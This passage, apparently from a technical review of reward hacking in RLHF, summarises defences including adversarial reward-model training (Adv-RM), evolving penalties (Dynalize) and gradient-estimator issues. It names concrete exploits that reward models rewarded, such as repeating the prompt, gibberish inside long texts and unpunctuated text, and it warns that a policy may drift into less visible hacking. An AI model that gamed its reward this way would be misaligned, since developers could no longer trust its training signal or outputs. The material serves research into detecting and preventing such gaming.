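| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The improvement is large on summaries and small on general instructions.

It is less clear that the weights caused the gain. Exact weights for long responses would vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. In a separate single-run test with Pythia 1B, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Resetting the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the complete method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without correcting the reward model.

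### Searching for exploits in advance

Repeated labelling finds an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to find exploits first. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards this adversarial policy for responses that score highly under the target reward model R₁ but poorly under a second one, R₂:

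adversarial reward = R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y)

This applies only if R₁ scores the response above the ordinary policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise, the adversarial policy receives a lower reward. The trainer then keeps the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and pairs each with an ordinary response. The new reward model learns to prefer the ordinary response in each pair.

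The attacks worked on several leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the high-scoring response was worse in 100% of tested pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the smaller Nemotron model and 79% for the larger one.

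Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with RLOO kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than without Adv-RM, so the main benefit was again protection from a late decline.

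Adv-RM needs no human labels for the new pairs, but it tripled the compute used, from 224 to 672 A100-hours. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

The adversarial search's main weakness is that it depends on disagreement between two reward models. If both score the worthless token C at 2, then with λ = 10 the adversarial reward is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, so the search avoids the error it should find. Models trained on the same comparisons are especially likely to share such errors.

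### Writing penalties during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model fixed and changes the total reward. In its method, Dynalize, a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge model then applies these penalties to every response.

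The researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks, while Dynalize allowed longer training and gave better final results. Without penalties, the policy's bad habits spread to most of its responses and even to its reasoning, which the reward model did not score. Dynalize still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had discovered, which suggests the retrained model did not capture everything the penalties did.

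All the automated methods share a risk. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. An evaluator can correct only the errors that it, or someone checking it, can detect.

### What retraining leaves uncorrected for backpropagation

None of these experiments on current language models tested whether retraining works better with one gradient estimator than another. Wolf and colleagues used PPO, Bukharin and colleagues used RLOO, and Wiliński and colleagues used GRPO. Ackermann and colleagues used both PPO and GRPO, but for policies of different sizes.

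Retraining may help REINFORCE more than the straight-through estimator, because new comparisons correct the scores of real text, which are all that REINFORCE uses, but don't directly correct the scores of mixtures. Suppose that retraining the earlier reward model, the one with the extra term 4w_B w_C, corrects C's score but leaves that term unchanged. The reward is then w_A + 4w_B w_C, and every real token has its correct score. The exact gradient for C's logit is −0.03, but the simple straight-through estimate averages 0.16, so it still raises C's logit on average.

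A GAN can train its discriminator on the generator's soft tokens, which are weighted mixtures of tokens and which people could never compare. But human text consists of one-hot vectors, so the discriminator may learn to recognise generated text by its fractional weights. Passing discrete tokens forward with a straight-through estimator removes that clue, but the discriminator then no longer trains on mixtures.
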